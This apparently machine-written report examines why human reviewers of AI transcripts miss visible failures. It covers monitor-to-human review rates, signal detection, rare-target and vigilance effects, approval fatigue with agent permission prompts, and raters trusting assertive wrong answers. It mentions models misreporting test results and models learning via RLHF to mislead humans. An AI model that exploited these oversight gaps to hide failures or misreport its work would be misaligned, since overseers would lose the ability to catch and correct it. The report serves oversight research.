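# Why human reviewers miss harmful behavior that is plainly present in model transcripts

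## What counts as a visible failure, and how misses are measured

A reviewer is anyone who reads a transcript of an AI model's work to judge what the model wrote and did. The transcript contains the model's messages, its calls to tools such as a web browser or a command line, the results those tools returned and, where the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. Some reviewers are paid to score answers, some attack a model to find its weak points (red-teaming), and others are programmers deciding whether to accept code that a model wrote. Any of them can read a transcript that contains a failure and not report it. Some of these misses happen because nothing in the text reveals the failure. The ones that need explaining are misses of visible failures, which a competent reader could identify from the transcript itself, given enough time and the right question.

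### Who reads transcripts, and why

Developers train models partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which involves a very large amount of paid work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors who mostly held open-ended conversations with the models of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, instead of scoring a fixed set of answers. Anthropic later used a model to search the traffic for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, more than half of them from Anthropic's own teams.

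Evaluators also read transcripts to learn why an agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools) failed, because a pass rate only measures how often it did. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 transcripts that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, collected by running agents based on nine models on 71 hacking exercises. Many were as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and a pass rate alone would have made those refusals look like inability.

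Safety teams inside AI companies mostly read transcripts sent to them by a monitor, a model that scores or flags transcripts for human review. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them set off by the company's own red-teaming. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, uses such disclosures to estimate that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches a human safety reviewer.

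Some reviewers are professionals who are responsible for the output themselves. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes. The physicians formally evaluated 356 of the notes (4.7%) and graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. The study sorted the errors into wrong inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias.

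### In the text, outside it, or across many outputs

The clearest examples of visible failures are ones that researchers create deliberately. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used scientific manuscripts altered so that each one contradicted itself. An abstract claims a 2.5× speed-up, but the results report 2.25×. A sentence says that a method "significantly outperforms the baseline" and then gives a p-value of 0.08, above the customary cutoff of 0.05. The reader has everything needed to catch the error, though the contradictory statements may be many pages apart. An agent's transcript can contain the same kind of contradiction, such as when the model tells the user that all tests passed but the test output further up lists two failures.

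Other failures can be detected only with outside evidence. If a model cites a court ruling that does not exist, a reviewer has to look the ruling up to find out. An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates the effect of access to such evidence, using AI reviewers in place of people. The reviewers checked drafts with seeded errors and could consult the source a fixed number of times. They caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A low detection rate on errors like these is poor evidence of inattention, since the reviewers with no lookups had no sign of the errors to notice.

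Whether a failure counts as visible depends on what the developer shows the reviewer. If the developer removes the tool results from a transcript, the reviewer can no longer see that the model's claim about the tests is false.

Only some omissions are visible in the transcript. If the user asked for four things and the model delivered three, a reviewer can see the gap by comparing the response with the request. But if the model left a warning out of a summary, a reviewer without the original document cannot know. Even when the evidence is present, readers find gaps hard to spot because they must recognize what is absent, as *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted notes in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out.

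Some failures appear only across many outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that rates applicants from video and is monitored by several overseers. One checks individual applicants for anything that could distort the rating, such as poor audio or an accent. Another tracks whether suitability ratings diverge between groups. The first overseer could work flawlessly and still miss a group-level bias, because no single rating contains it. The same is true of a political slant that is slight in any one answer. For this reason, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, tell analysts to decide beforehand whether the signal they want lies in a message, a whole transcript or a population of transcripts. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an auditing tool that groups finished reports so that practitioners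 can find recurring failures that one audit would not easily show.

### Where a review loses a failure

Radiology has the best-developed account of how trained readers miss things in plain view. Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and a colleague recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, then sorted the misses by where and how long the clinicians had looked. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) summarizes the results. In about 30% of misses, the eyes never landed on the nodule (a search error). In about 25%, they landed briefly and moved on (a recognition error). In the remaining 45%, the clinician looked long or repeatedly but still did not report the nodule (a decision error). The cutoff between brief and long was 600 milliseconds of gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding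 and improving diagnostic interpretation*. Gaze is indirect evidence of thought, so the split between recognition and decision errors is less certain than the percentages make it look. It is more certain that clinicians had looked at roughly 70% of the nodules they missed.

A review of AI transcripts has more places to go wrong, because most transcripts, unlike most X-rays, never get a human reader at all. For a failure to be reported, five things have to happen:

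- someone or something selects the transcript for review;
- the reviewer reads the passage that contains the fault;
- the reviewer recognizes it as a fault;
- the reviewer judges it serious enough to matter;
- the reviewer reports it.

In an invented example, a company's transcripts contain 100 visible failures. Selection sends 20% of them to a human reviewer, who reads the relevant passage in 70% of those cases and recognizes the fault in 60% of the passages read. Judging and reporting, treated here as one stage, succeed for 80% of the recognized faults. Each rate applies only to the failures left after the previous step, so the share reported is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.067. The reviewer receives 20 failures, reads the relevant passage in 14, recognizes about 8 and reports about 7.

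In this example, reviewers who are not especially careless report about a third of the bad transcripts they receive (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.34), and most of the loss happens before a human sees the transcript. Training that raised recognition from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the share of bad transcripts reported from 7% to 10%, while doubling the selection rate would increase it to 13%. Most experiments give their subjects the transcript, which sets selection to 100%, so their detection rates correspond to the 34% here, not the 7%.

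The rate at which failures are selected for human reading is unknown. Reading fifty of 100,000 flagged transcripts means reading one in 2,000, but automated filters and AI-written summaries choose the fifty, presumably much better than chance would. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate either the summarizing or the human review that follows it, so the size of that advantage over chance is unknown.

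Reviewers can also notice a failure but misjudge it or leave it out of their report. The auditing tool in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* has one component that separates noticing a suspicious response from judging whether it is a failure, and another that drafts the report, because its designers found that documentation was also a bottleneck. In a test on 115 papers with one deliberate error each, *ProReviewer* (2026), an AI system for reviewing scientific papers, found 27% of the errors. An error counted as found if the final review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. The system's working log showed that it had identified some of the missed errors but left them out of the review. Human reviewers seldom keep such a log, so researchers who collect only their final reports cannot tell whether a reviewer overlooked a fault or noticed it and didn't report it.

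### How researchers know what reviewers missed

A report with no findings can mean either that the transcript contained no failures or that the reviewer missed them. To count misses, researchers need to know independently where the failures are, and each way of finding out distorts the count differently.

Researchers can measure misses by planting errors themselves. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. The study did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence would have scored very well. No one knows how closely the planted errors match the ones psychologists really make. Planted errors may also be too easy to find. *Beyond Imitation*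 (2026) used contradictions written by a language model and raises the concern that odd wording would give them away. Human raters who checked 50 of them gave the altered passages lower marks for flow. People also behave differently when they suspect a test. All of this pushes measured detection above what happens in ordinary work. A partial exception is that a reviewer who reports a real error the researchers did not plant may be marked down for a false alarm.

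A large advantage of planting flaws is that it can measure the whole chain of monitors and human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues propose seeding flaws across all of a company's agent activity and counting the share that gets past both. Outside testers have tested the monitors this way, but nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers behind them.

An answer key lets researchers test reviewers on mistakes the model made itself. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used questions about long passages, which three to five people had answered without a time limit to establish the key, and programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. Reviewers then had 3 minutes to judge an answer or 10 minutes to judge a program, and could run the programs on inputs of their choosing. Using natural errors is an advantage, but keys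 exist only for tasks with a checkable answer, which leaves out most of what a safety team worries about. A key also doesn't show whether a reader could have seen why an output was wrong. Small scoring choices affect the results too. Reviewers gave their confidence in steps of 25%, and the researchers counted exactly 50% as rejecting the output, so a reviewer who was undecided about a wrong answer was recorded as having caught it.

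Where no answer key exists, an expert can review the material later to count misses, but the count can depend on what the expert already knows. In *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms*, Vandendaele, Jidkova and colleagues (2022) studied 210 mammograms that screeners had passed as negative, from women whose cancer was found in the next screening round. One very experienced radiologist reread them in steps. With the later, positive mammogram alongside, the radiologist classed 25 of the 210 (11.9%) as showing a clearly visible tumor. After learning the tumor's location, size and type, the radiologist put 39 of the same 210 images (18.6%) in that class. Vandendaele and colleagues decline to call all 39 screening errors, and they name the reliance on a single reader as a major limitation.

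People who know an outcome tend to overrate how likely it looked beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* describes it as a persistent problem for anyone who judges afterwards whether a doctor erred. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that in court, an abnormality becomes obvious even to jurors once somebody has pointed it out. Investigators who read an agent's log after an incident are in the same position as those jurors. The definition of a visible failure assumes that the reader is asking "the right question", but people often know what that question is only in hindsight. A failure can therefore count as visible even if the reviewer who missed it was not negligent.

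Second readers can also lean on the first verdict. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author reread 90 agent transcripts while seeing the automatic labels, and confirmed every label in a single step for 67 of them. Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the automatic result from raters, and using several raters where the judgment is subjective. High agreement can mislead even when second readers judge independently. Human labels for whether the agent had really verified its work were "no" in 75 of 81 cases, so a detector that always output "no" would have matched 93% of them. The actual detector's Cohen's kappa was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

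Experts who reread only flagged items will find false alarms but never misses. Rereading a random sample of the unflagged items fixes this. *TensorBound* (2026) used this method on software bug reports. Two people read 600 of the 6,729 reports that an initial filter had rejected and found four that belonged in the study. At that rate, the filter wrongly rejected about 45 reports, compared with 264 that the study kept. Because this estimate is based on only four reports, the usual 95% interval is wide, from about 12 to about 115. Measuring rare failures this way therefore takes a lot of reading. A quicker check is to compare one detector with another. OpenAI, for example, reported that its monitor had flagged every session that employees had separately complained about. This comparison doesn't show how many sessions both the monitor and the employees missed.

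### Detection, false alarms and the reviewer's threshold

The detection rate is the share of real failures that reviewers report, and the miss rate is the share they don't report. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable transcripts that reviewers report as failures. Precision is the share of reports that are correct. The first three measures are defined independently of prevalence, the share of reviewed transcripts that contain a failure, but precision depends heavily on it.

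Suppose reviewers read 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 (1%) contain a failure. At a detection rate of 65%, they catch 65 of the failures, and at a false alarm rate of 5%, they also report 495 of the 9,900 acceptable transcripts. Of their 560 reports, 65 are correct, a precision of 12%, so about seven in eight are false alarms.

Neither rate alone describes the reviewer, because anyone can catch more failures by reporting more freely. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it for people who check AI outputs, and distinguish how well a person can tell errors from acceptable outputs (sensitivity) from how readily the person reports an error on given evidence (response bias). The model assumes that every transcript produces some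 degree of suspicion in the reader, that suspicion follows a bell curve for acceptable transcripts and another, higher one for bad transcripts, and that the reader reports whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit) − z(false alarm)

Here "hit" is the detection rate, and z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share below it. The threshold, or criterion, is

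c = −½[z(hit) + z(false alarm)]

A positive c means that a reviewer is reluctant to report. In the example, z(0.65) is 0.39 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.0 and c is about 0.6. These reviewers discriminate fairly well but tend not to report. With the same d′ and a criterion of zero, they would catch 84 failures instead of 65, but they would also raise about a thousand more false alarms.

| Invented case, 10,000 transcripts | Prevalence | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
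|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant reviewers (c about 0.6) | 1% | 65% | 5% | 65 | 495 | 12% |
| Same d′, neutral criterion (c = 0) | 1% | 84% | 15.5% | 84 | 1,535 | 5% |
| Reluctant reviewers, half the transcripts bad | 50% | 65% | 5% | 3,250 | 250 | 93% |

The last row shows why precision measured on a test set with many failures does not carry over to ordinary work, where failures are rarer. Even that row rests on the optimistic assumption that reviewers behave the same at both prevalences.

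When reviewers or monitors give a graded score instead of a yes or no, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable transcript, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a d′ of 2.0 gives an AUC of about 0.92, so the same reviewers whose reports were wrong seven times out of eight have a high AUC.

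Some terms mean different things in different fields. In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the detection rate, not d′. "False positive" is more confusing because most researchers who study detection use it to mean a false alarm, while Wen and colleagues count "correct" as the positive verdict. Their human false positive rate is therefore the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted as right, which this report calls a miss rate. In one question-answering setup, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% after RLHF, so reviewers' detection rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9%.

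## Rare failures and long text: the limits of attention

People searching pictures miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Transcript reviewers may likewise miss a larger share of failures when one transcript in a hundred is bad than when half are. But most of what psychologists know about missed targets comes from pictures, and only a few experiments have tested whether readers of text and code miss things for the same reasons.

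### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered displays that somewhat resembled airport baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists later studies that found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

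Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested expert mammographers on the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the experts missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where few women screened have cancer, and 12% in a session where cancers were common.

The rarity of a particular kind of target matters too. Stephen Mitroff's group studied players of a phone game about airport screening, with 78 illegal items to find. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice recognizing the rarest items, so expecting them less may not explain the whole gap. If transcript reviewers are similar, someone who reports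 sloppy answers all day could still be poor at spotting a fabricated test result, because they might see only one a year.

### Reluctance, haste or stopping early

Wolfe and colleagues first explained the effect by suggesting that people stop searching too early. Each time people correctly answer that no target is present, they spend slightly less time on the next display, until they stop before they would have found a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed instead that people often recognize the rare target but press the "absent" key too soon.

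In a test of this, 20 young adults looked for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Each person did 1,400 searches, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays contained a tool. Only ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Prevalence | Missed, no correction key | False alarms, no correction key | d′ | c | Missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
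| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

The values of d′ and c come from applying signal detection formulas to the group averages. They suggest that people without the key could tell tools from other objects equally well at every prevalence but became more reluctant to report a tool as tools became rare. These estimates are rough because those ten people together made fewer than ten false alarms in each block.

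A rise in c could come from people doubting that the object is a tool or from people pressing "absent" just before they recognize it. The correction key helps to distinguish the two, because someone who never noticed the tool has no reason to use it. People with the key initially missed 27% of the tools in the rarest condition, and their corrections brought this down to 10%. Across the experiment, 94% of corrections fixed a miss. Ten people per group is too few to support Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence has no effect on misses once people can correct themselves. Even after corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but a real effect could easily go undetected in groups this small.

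Later work also suggests that haste is only part of the explanation. Wolfe and colleagues slowed people down by penalizing them for answering too fast, but these people still missed many rare targets. Michael Van Wert and colleagues let people searching simulated baggage correct their answers, and the effect persisted. The chance to correct an answer might not help people who never looked at the target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking findings that people look at fewer objects in each display when targets are rare.

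Early stopping doesn't explain every miss either. People who monitor a continuously moving display still miss rare targets, even though they have no separate searches to end early. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes these misses to a higher threshold for treating an item as a target.

In some experiments rarity has the opposite effect: people widen a category as its examples become rare, and count borderline cases they would previously have rejected. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, examines whether feedback on their answers determines which of the two effects people show. Transcript reviewers often get no feedback, so it isn't safe to assume that rarity always makes them more reluctant to flag problems.

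The dispute matters because a correction button would help with hasty answers but not with passages that a reviewer skipped. Fleck and Mitroff pointed out that their volunteers took under three seconds per display, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They doubted that haste explained radiologists' misses, and cited a 2003 study by David Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. The later mammography result suggests that low prevalence does affect slow, expert readers. Reading a long transcript is closer to the radiologists' work, while approving an agent's commands is closer to the volunteers' quick searches.

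None of these experiments used prose, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to transcripts. The shift in threshold seems the most likely result to carry over, since anyone who gives yes-or-no verdicts has a threshold. For example, reviewers with a d′ of 2.0 and a neutral threshold when failures are common would catch 84% of them. If c rose by 0.8, as it did between the 50% and 2% blocks of Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, they would catch only 58%, while their false alarm rate would fall from 16% to about 4%. That might be a sensible trade when false alarms cause serious problems, but not when the rare failure is what the company most needs to know about.

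### Hours of watching

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals late in a shift. He built a clock-like device whose pointer made a small jump about once a second. Roughly 12 times in half an hour, at irregular moments, the pointer made a double jump, and people had to press a key when they saw it. Sessions usually lasted two hours, but after half an hour performance had already dropped by 10% to 15%, a decline psychologists now call the vigilance decrement. The research led to much shorter shifts for radar operators.

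A developer watching an agent's commands scroll past is in a similar position to Mackworth's volunteers, because signals are rare and disappear if missed. A reviewer reading a stored transcript can pause, reread or stop for the day, and the text is more varied than a moving pointer, so the decline in attention may be smaller. But a long transcript can take far longer than half an hour to read, and Mackworth's results give no reason to expect the last hour to get as much attention as the first.

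### Failures the reviewer wasn't looking for

People also overlook things in plain view when they are concentrating on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in CT scans of lungs. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, far larger than a nodule, into the last set of scans. Twenty of the 24 didn't report it, though eye-tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

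Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, ran a version of this experiment with text. They gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and three minutes to describe any abnormalities in each. The report on a chest and abdomen scan contained a sentence that didn't belong. For 44 physicians it was a line from the television show *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them noticed it. For the other 46 it was a normal result from an eye examination, and only 22% noticed. Experienced physicians had no statistically significant advantage over residents.

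This result is the closest to a reviewer missing a visible failure in a transcript. People told to look for the inserted text found it easily, so the misses weren't because the text was hard to find. The large gap between the two sentences also suggests that readers miss an error more easily when it uses the document's usual vocabulary. An agent's log contains hundreds of ordinary-looking commands, and a command that exceeds what the user allowed can look much like the rest.

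The 22% probably understates how many physicians noticed the eye examination, because the sentence was harmless and a physician might have seen it without bothering to mark it. Kates and colleagues counted even an underline as noticing. Only one of the 90 physicians wrote that they would contact the radiology department about the odd sentence.

The readers had no reason to expect the gorilla or the stray sentence. A safety reviewer usually knows in general terms what counts as a failure, so the comparison is less direct. *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* distinguishes inattentional blindness from misses of things people were looking for "in a general way", such as an unrelated tumor in a scan ordered for pneumonia. A reviewer told to report "anything concerning" is in that second situation. People can miss errors even when the task is narrow and familiar. Nartker,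 Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, give the example of a repeated word left in a carefully proofread email.

### After the first fault

Radiologists sometimes find one abnormality and miss a second. They call this satisfaction of search, because the original explanation was that the first find satisfied them and they stopped looking. In one experiment, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest X-rays that already showed other abnormalities. Radiologists then reported fewer of the original abnormalities than on the unaltered X-rays. Another explanation is that people keep looking, but the first find takes up attention and memory they would have used to find the second. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* treats the effect as distinct from inattentional blindness, since the second abnormality is something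 the radiologist is supposed to find.

One experiment on code review gives a rough test of whether finding one defect makes reviewers less likely to find another. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 developers to review a change to five short files, two of which contained an unrelated defect. Of the 52 developers who found one particular defect, 26 (50%) also found the other. Of the 54 who missed that defect, 24 (44%) found the other. Finding one defect didn't visibly reduce the chance of finding the other.

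Fregnan and colleagues ran this comparison to rule out a bias in their experiment, and it can't show whether satisfaction of search occurs in code review. Careful developers are more likely to find both defects, which would produce a difference in the direction observed and could hide a modest satisfaction-of-search effect. The files were also short, whereas in a novel-length transcript, a reviewer who has already found grounds to reject the output has a practical reason to stop, even if their attention hasn't declined.

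### Length as reading load

Length can make an answer look better than it is, and it also gives the reviewer more to read. Fregnan and colleagues designed their experiment to measure the effect of a file's position in the review. They swapped which defect came in the first file and which in the last, without telling the developers that there were any defects.

The first defect was in code that calculated discounts. A comment promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. Anyone who compared the two could see the mismatch. When the file came first, 34 of 56 developers (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The detection rate fell by about 41%, and the odds of detection (the ratio of finding to missing) fell by 64%. The other defect gave UK customers the wrong shipping charge. Developers found it 52% of the time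 in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Developers had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The review was fairly short, with around 300 lines at most across all five files, yet developers found one of the defects less often when it was in the last file. After the researchers revealed the defects, about three-quarters of the developers said that position hadn't affected whether they found them.

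This evidence applies to transcripts better than the visual search experiments do, because the developers had to read text and work out what it meant. But the experiment used only two defects, which is too few to show how general the effect is, and one of them showed no clear effect. Direct measurements of how people's detection rate changes with the length of an AI transcript are hard to find.

The closest large study, *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), analyzed 330,343 sets of proposed code changes in ordinary software projects. Each set covered at least two files. The study counted a file as having a missed bug if the next change to it was a bug fix. By that measure, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth had a missed bug, a very weak relationship between position and missed bugs.

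The measure is also crude. Rahman and colleagues identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in developers' descriptions, and a bug fixed later may not have existed when the reviewer read the file. The bug rate was above 60% for changes to two or three files, 35% for changes to ten files, and near 60% again for changes to more than twenty. This odd pattern suggests that something besides the quality of review affected the bug rate.

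The figures on comments are more informative about attention. Each additional file in a change reduced the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. If that rate held, ten more files would reduce the odds by about 60% (0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Reviewers can read a file without commenting on it, so a file with no comments may still have been read. Files with comments also did not have fewer later bugs. Rahman and colleagues call this an "attention-effectiveness gap", and it is a reason not to use the number of comments to measure review quality. Complicated files attract both comments and bugs, though, so the gap doesn't show that the comments were useless.

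Agent transcripts can be much longer than any of these reviews. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 100,000 tokens of ordinary English are about 75,000 words. At 240 words a minute, a reasonable speed for silent reading, a person needs 5.2 hours to read them. At half that speed, which is more realistic for someone checking claims against tool results, it takes more than 10 hours. Code and logs contain fewer words per token, but people read them more slowly.

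People at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts each week. If all of them were this long, reading them in full at normal speed would take 260 hours, a full working week for six or seven people.

Most reviewers have to skip part of the transcript. Someone with half an hour can read 7,200 words, about 10% of it. If the failure is in a single passage and the reviewer doesn't know where, the chance of reading that passage is also about 10%. If the failure is a contradiction between two passages and the reviewer picks pages at random, the chance of reading both is about 1%. Even a reviewer who reads half the transcript has only a 25% chance of reading both.

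Reviewers search for keywords, go to the end, or follow up a flag from an AI monitor rather than picking pages at random. These methods improve the odds of finding a failure that leaves an obvious word to search for, but they help less with a contradiction between two sentences that each look normal. AI monitors can also have trouble with long transcripts.

A reviewer can read both passages and still miss the failure if they have forgotten the first by the time they reach the second. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment by Tobias Baum and colleagues in which programmers with greater working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task, found more of the defects spread across several places in the code. Working memory was only weakly related to finding other defects. Long transcripts are therefore likely to reduce detection most for failures that a reader can only find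 by comparing passages.

### Approving one command after another

Coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Each request is a very short review, and a developer may do dozens or hundreds a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

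A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 1% of commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. In Anthropic's comparison, users reject 3% of commands and 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting. Users may read plans more carefully, but they can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and they seldom have such preferences about a routine command.

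Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so the text usually contained enough information to recognize the danger.

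Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the misses, because testers missed about 83% even early on. They may have arrived with a habit of approving, or they may not have expected anything dangerous in a test environment where they had nothing to lose.

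That last possibility limits how far the results apply to developers working on their own projects, who have more reason to care. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the result to justify making automatic approval the default. The company doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so readers can't separate the testers' sensitivity to harmful commands from their reluctance to refuse.

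People did much better in an independent developer's web game, described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players approved or denied an imaginary agent's commands against the clock, and over more than 40,000 runs they missed about one threat in three. They had chosen to take part, they knew they were looking for threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw contained one. These three conditions probably raised detection compared with ordinary work, while the time pressure probably lowered it. The developer says the game isn't an academic study.

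Players who caught more threats often did so by blocking more commands overall. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. When shown one harmless command that changed a software setting, players blocked it 59% of the time.

Players of the game also missed only 12% of plainly destructive commands, but 35% of commands that tried to access files outside the agent's task, which take a second look to catch. The command they missed most often, in 65% of cases, had a familiar name and ran a script whose suspicious contents were shown in the log just above the prompt. Many players evidently judged the command by its name. The game didn't track eye movements, so nobody knows how many players read the log and still missed the problem.

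Many users have responded to the volume of prompts by turning some or all of them off. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point turned prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled.

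## Fluent, long and confident answers that are wrong

A reviewer can read a whole answer attentively and still accept a false claim because the answer reads well. This is most likely when the reviewer doesn't have time to check the claim.

### Why reviewers judge by the way an answer sounds

Checking an answer with ten factual claims takes half an hour if each claim takes three minutes to look up, but a reader can tell within seconds whether the answer sounds knowledgeable. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, argue that people who rate model output look for such shortcuts, and expect them to rely more on fluency and complex language than on properties that take effort to check, such as factual accuracy.

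Judging an answer by how fluent, detailed and confident it sounds works fairly well on human writers, because people who know little about a subject usually struggle to write about it smoothly and in detail. Language models, however, write smoothly about nearly everything. In an invented example, a human expert and a model are each right half the time. The expert sounds confident in 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so a confident answer from the expert has a 75% chance of being right (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). The model sounds confident in 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so the chance is only 53%. A reviewer who trusts the model's confident answers as much as the expert's will expect three in four to be right, when only about half are.

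Raters' pay indicates how little checking they can do. Hosking and colleagues asked online workers to look for seven kinds of error and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a worker had to read the prompt and both answers and make 14 decisions about errors, seven for each answer, or about one every 12 seconds.

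Most of these workers were paying attention. In an earlier round, the researchers sometimes included an answer to a different prompt, and raters scored it below the answer it was paired with more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than they should have. Being misplaced doesn't make an answer less true, so the raters' poor overall impression had apparently affected their judgment of the facts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that first impressions are responsible. A good first impression could lead raters to miss errors in the same way.

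### Assured answers

Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They instructed five models to answer either cautiously or with authority. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language, and some answers were written with no instruction about style. Workers marked errors in 1,500 answers without seeing the instructions. The three researchers then checked a sample of 300 to estimate how many errors there really were. The table leaves out refusals.

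| Style of answer | Factual errors: workers / researchers | Misstates the request: workers / researchers | Repeats itself: workers / researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 14.6% | 2.3% / 4.2% |
| No instruction | 4.3% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 15.2% | 3.2% / 5.1% |
| Assertive | 2.2% / 24.6% | 2.6% / 19.3% | 1.2% / 10.5% |

Workers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The workers' figure was 57% of the researchers' for cautious answers, 21% for answers with no instruction and 9% for assertive ones. These percentages are roughly the workers' detection rates if every error they marked was real, and the true rates are lower if some were false alarms.

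The other two columns matter more for visible failures, because a rater can tell that an answer repeats itself or misstates the request just by reading it and the prompt. Workers missed these errors too, and the gap between them and the researchers was again widest for assertive answers.

The researchers' figures are less solid than the workers'. Their sample of 300 answers covered five styles, with about 60 answers for each, so the 24.6% is about 14 answers with factual errors and the 12.5% is about six. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their labels as not strictly unbiased. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for factual mistakes. Still, workers marked three times as many factual errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, and nothing in the researchers' check suggests that the cautious answers actually contained that many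 more.

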